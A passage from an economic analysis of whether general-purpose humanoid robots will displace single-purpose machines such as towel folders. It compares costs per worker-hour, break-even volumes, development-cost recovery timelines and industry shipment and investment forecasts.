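Which robot is cheaper also depends on how much the laundry folds. If the laundry can share the general robot with other jobs, it pays only for the hours the robot spends folding. With $8 of help, the general robot is cheaper below about 49 worker-hours of folding a week, and the towel folder is cheaper above that.

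The towel folder's price can fall too. At $80,000, it would cost $9.30 per worker-hour when fully busy. With at least 62 worker-hours of folding a week, it would cost less than even a general robot that needed little help. Its maker might reach that price by using the same cheap arms as the general robot, with simpler software.

The processor model shows how quickly the towel folder could lose its lead. The general robot's cost is now about 1.36 times the folder's. If general robots did 25% more work per dollar each year and the folder did not improve, the folder would lead for 1.4 years, and its maker would have to sell 500 in that time to recover its development cost. If general robots improved by 5% a year instead, the folder would lead for more than six years, and its maker would have to sell about 80 a year to reach 500.

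A laundry that already owns a towel folder would switch later than a new buyer because it has already paid for the hardware. Its remaining costs, service and help, are only $5.10 per worker-hour. Even at the faster rate of improvement, a general robot would take about five years to become that cheap, and the folder would be worn out by then.

### Three possible outcomes

General-purpose robots could replace single-purpose robots entirely, replace them in all but high-volume jobs, or operate single-purpose machines for people. All three could happen at once, in different jobs.

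Replacement is most likely where the single-purpose product already resembles a general robot. A stationary robot that folds clothes at home needs two arms, cameras and a model that recognizes clothes, and a general robot adds mostly wheels and more training. Weave has moved from the stationary kind to the general kind. A restaurant's dishwashing robot could face the same competition, though its specialized fingers and its maker's service network would help protect it.

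Where speed matters and the same job fills the day, single-purpose robots will probably do the high-volume work and general-purpose robots the rest. In the laundry example, the towel folder is the better choice only above a certain amount of folding. A very large laundry might prefer a robot that feeds 500 to 600 textiles an hour into a folding machine, while a small one might use a general-purpose robot that also loads its washing machines. Industrial robots in car factories seem least likely to be replaced, because matching their speed and strength would be expensive.

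General robots that operate single-purpose machines would make those machines more useful. Dyna's new partly humanoid robot, Taku, can load washing machines and fold towels, the company told ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026). It leaves the washing to a machine that already does it well. Such a robot would also work well with a dishwasher, because loading one is much easier than cleaning a whole kitchen. Buchner and colleagues rate loading a plate at level 2 or 3 on their five-level scale of ability, but cleaning the kitchen at level 5, which they call "largely aspirational".

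This outcome would be good for companies that make dishwashers and washing machines, and bad for those that sell single-purpose robots to load them. The safest product for a robot appliance maker is one that a general-purpose robot would use instead of doing the same job itself.

### How much time a narrow product needs

A company that starts on a new towel folder in early 2027 might spend two years developing it. If it sold 50 in the first year and annual sales then rose by 50 each year, it would reach 500 sales and recover its $15 million at the end of 2032, four years after launch.

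Niko Ciminelli, the SemiAnalysis adviser, told Schneider in June 2026 that robots able to move around and do coarse handling would become available to everybody within two to four years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The next table shows how late a company could have launched its product and still recover its development cost by mid-2030, assuming the same sales growth and a margin of $30,000 per robot.

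| Development cost | Robots to sell | Years of sales needed | Latest launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 100 | 1.5 | Start of 2029 |
| $15 million | 500 | 4 | Mid-2026 |
| $45 million | 1,500 | 7.25 | Spring 2023 |

If Ciminelli is right and new sales stop in mid-2030, a company starting now could still make money from a product that costs $3 million to develop, but not from one that costs $15 million. Renting a robot foundation model instead of building one might keep development costs low enough to make a profit. The mid-2030 date is probably too early, since a general-purpose robot that can handle towels may not be as fast or as cheap as the towel folder by then. In the same interview, Knuhtsen told Schneider that much of what they were discussing was a single task, moving a box from one place to another.

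Forecasts of shipments are harder to use because they disagree widely. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Reuters. Counterpoint expects only a little over 50,000 in 2026. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030, and Buchner and colleagues found analysts' projections ranging from under 1 million to more than 6 million.

Humanoids sold for entertainment don't compete with single-purpose machines such as towel folders. If factories and warehouses took 18% of humanoids in 2030, as they did in early 2026, they would receive about 92,000 under IDC's forecast and 216,000 under Bank of America's. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to install 806,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2029. At those volumes, humanoids would be a growing addition to industrial robots rather than a replacement for them. However, Counterpoint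 expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment and research within five years, which would make the 18% too low.

Falling investment could delay general-purpose robots. Investment in Chinese humanoid companies fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock market listing, and Chinese regulators have slowed listings by humanoid makers, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). But Unitree, which also sells robot dogs, made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). With that profit, it can keep improving its robots even if investors lose interest.

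A customer takes less risk than the maker. A laundry that buys a towel folder in early 2027 and recovers the price in two years will break even by early 2029, near the start of Ciminelli's range. The laundry's main risk is that the maker closes and nobody is left to repair the robot, so buyers have reason to ask who would then supply parts and software.
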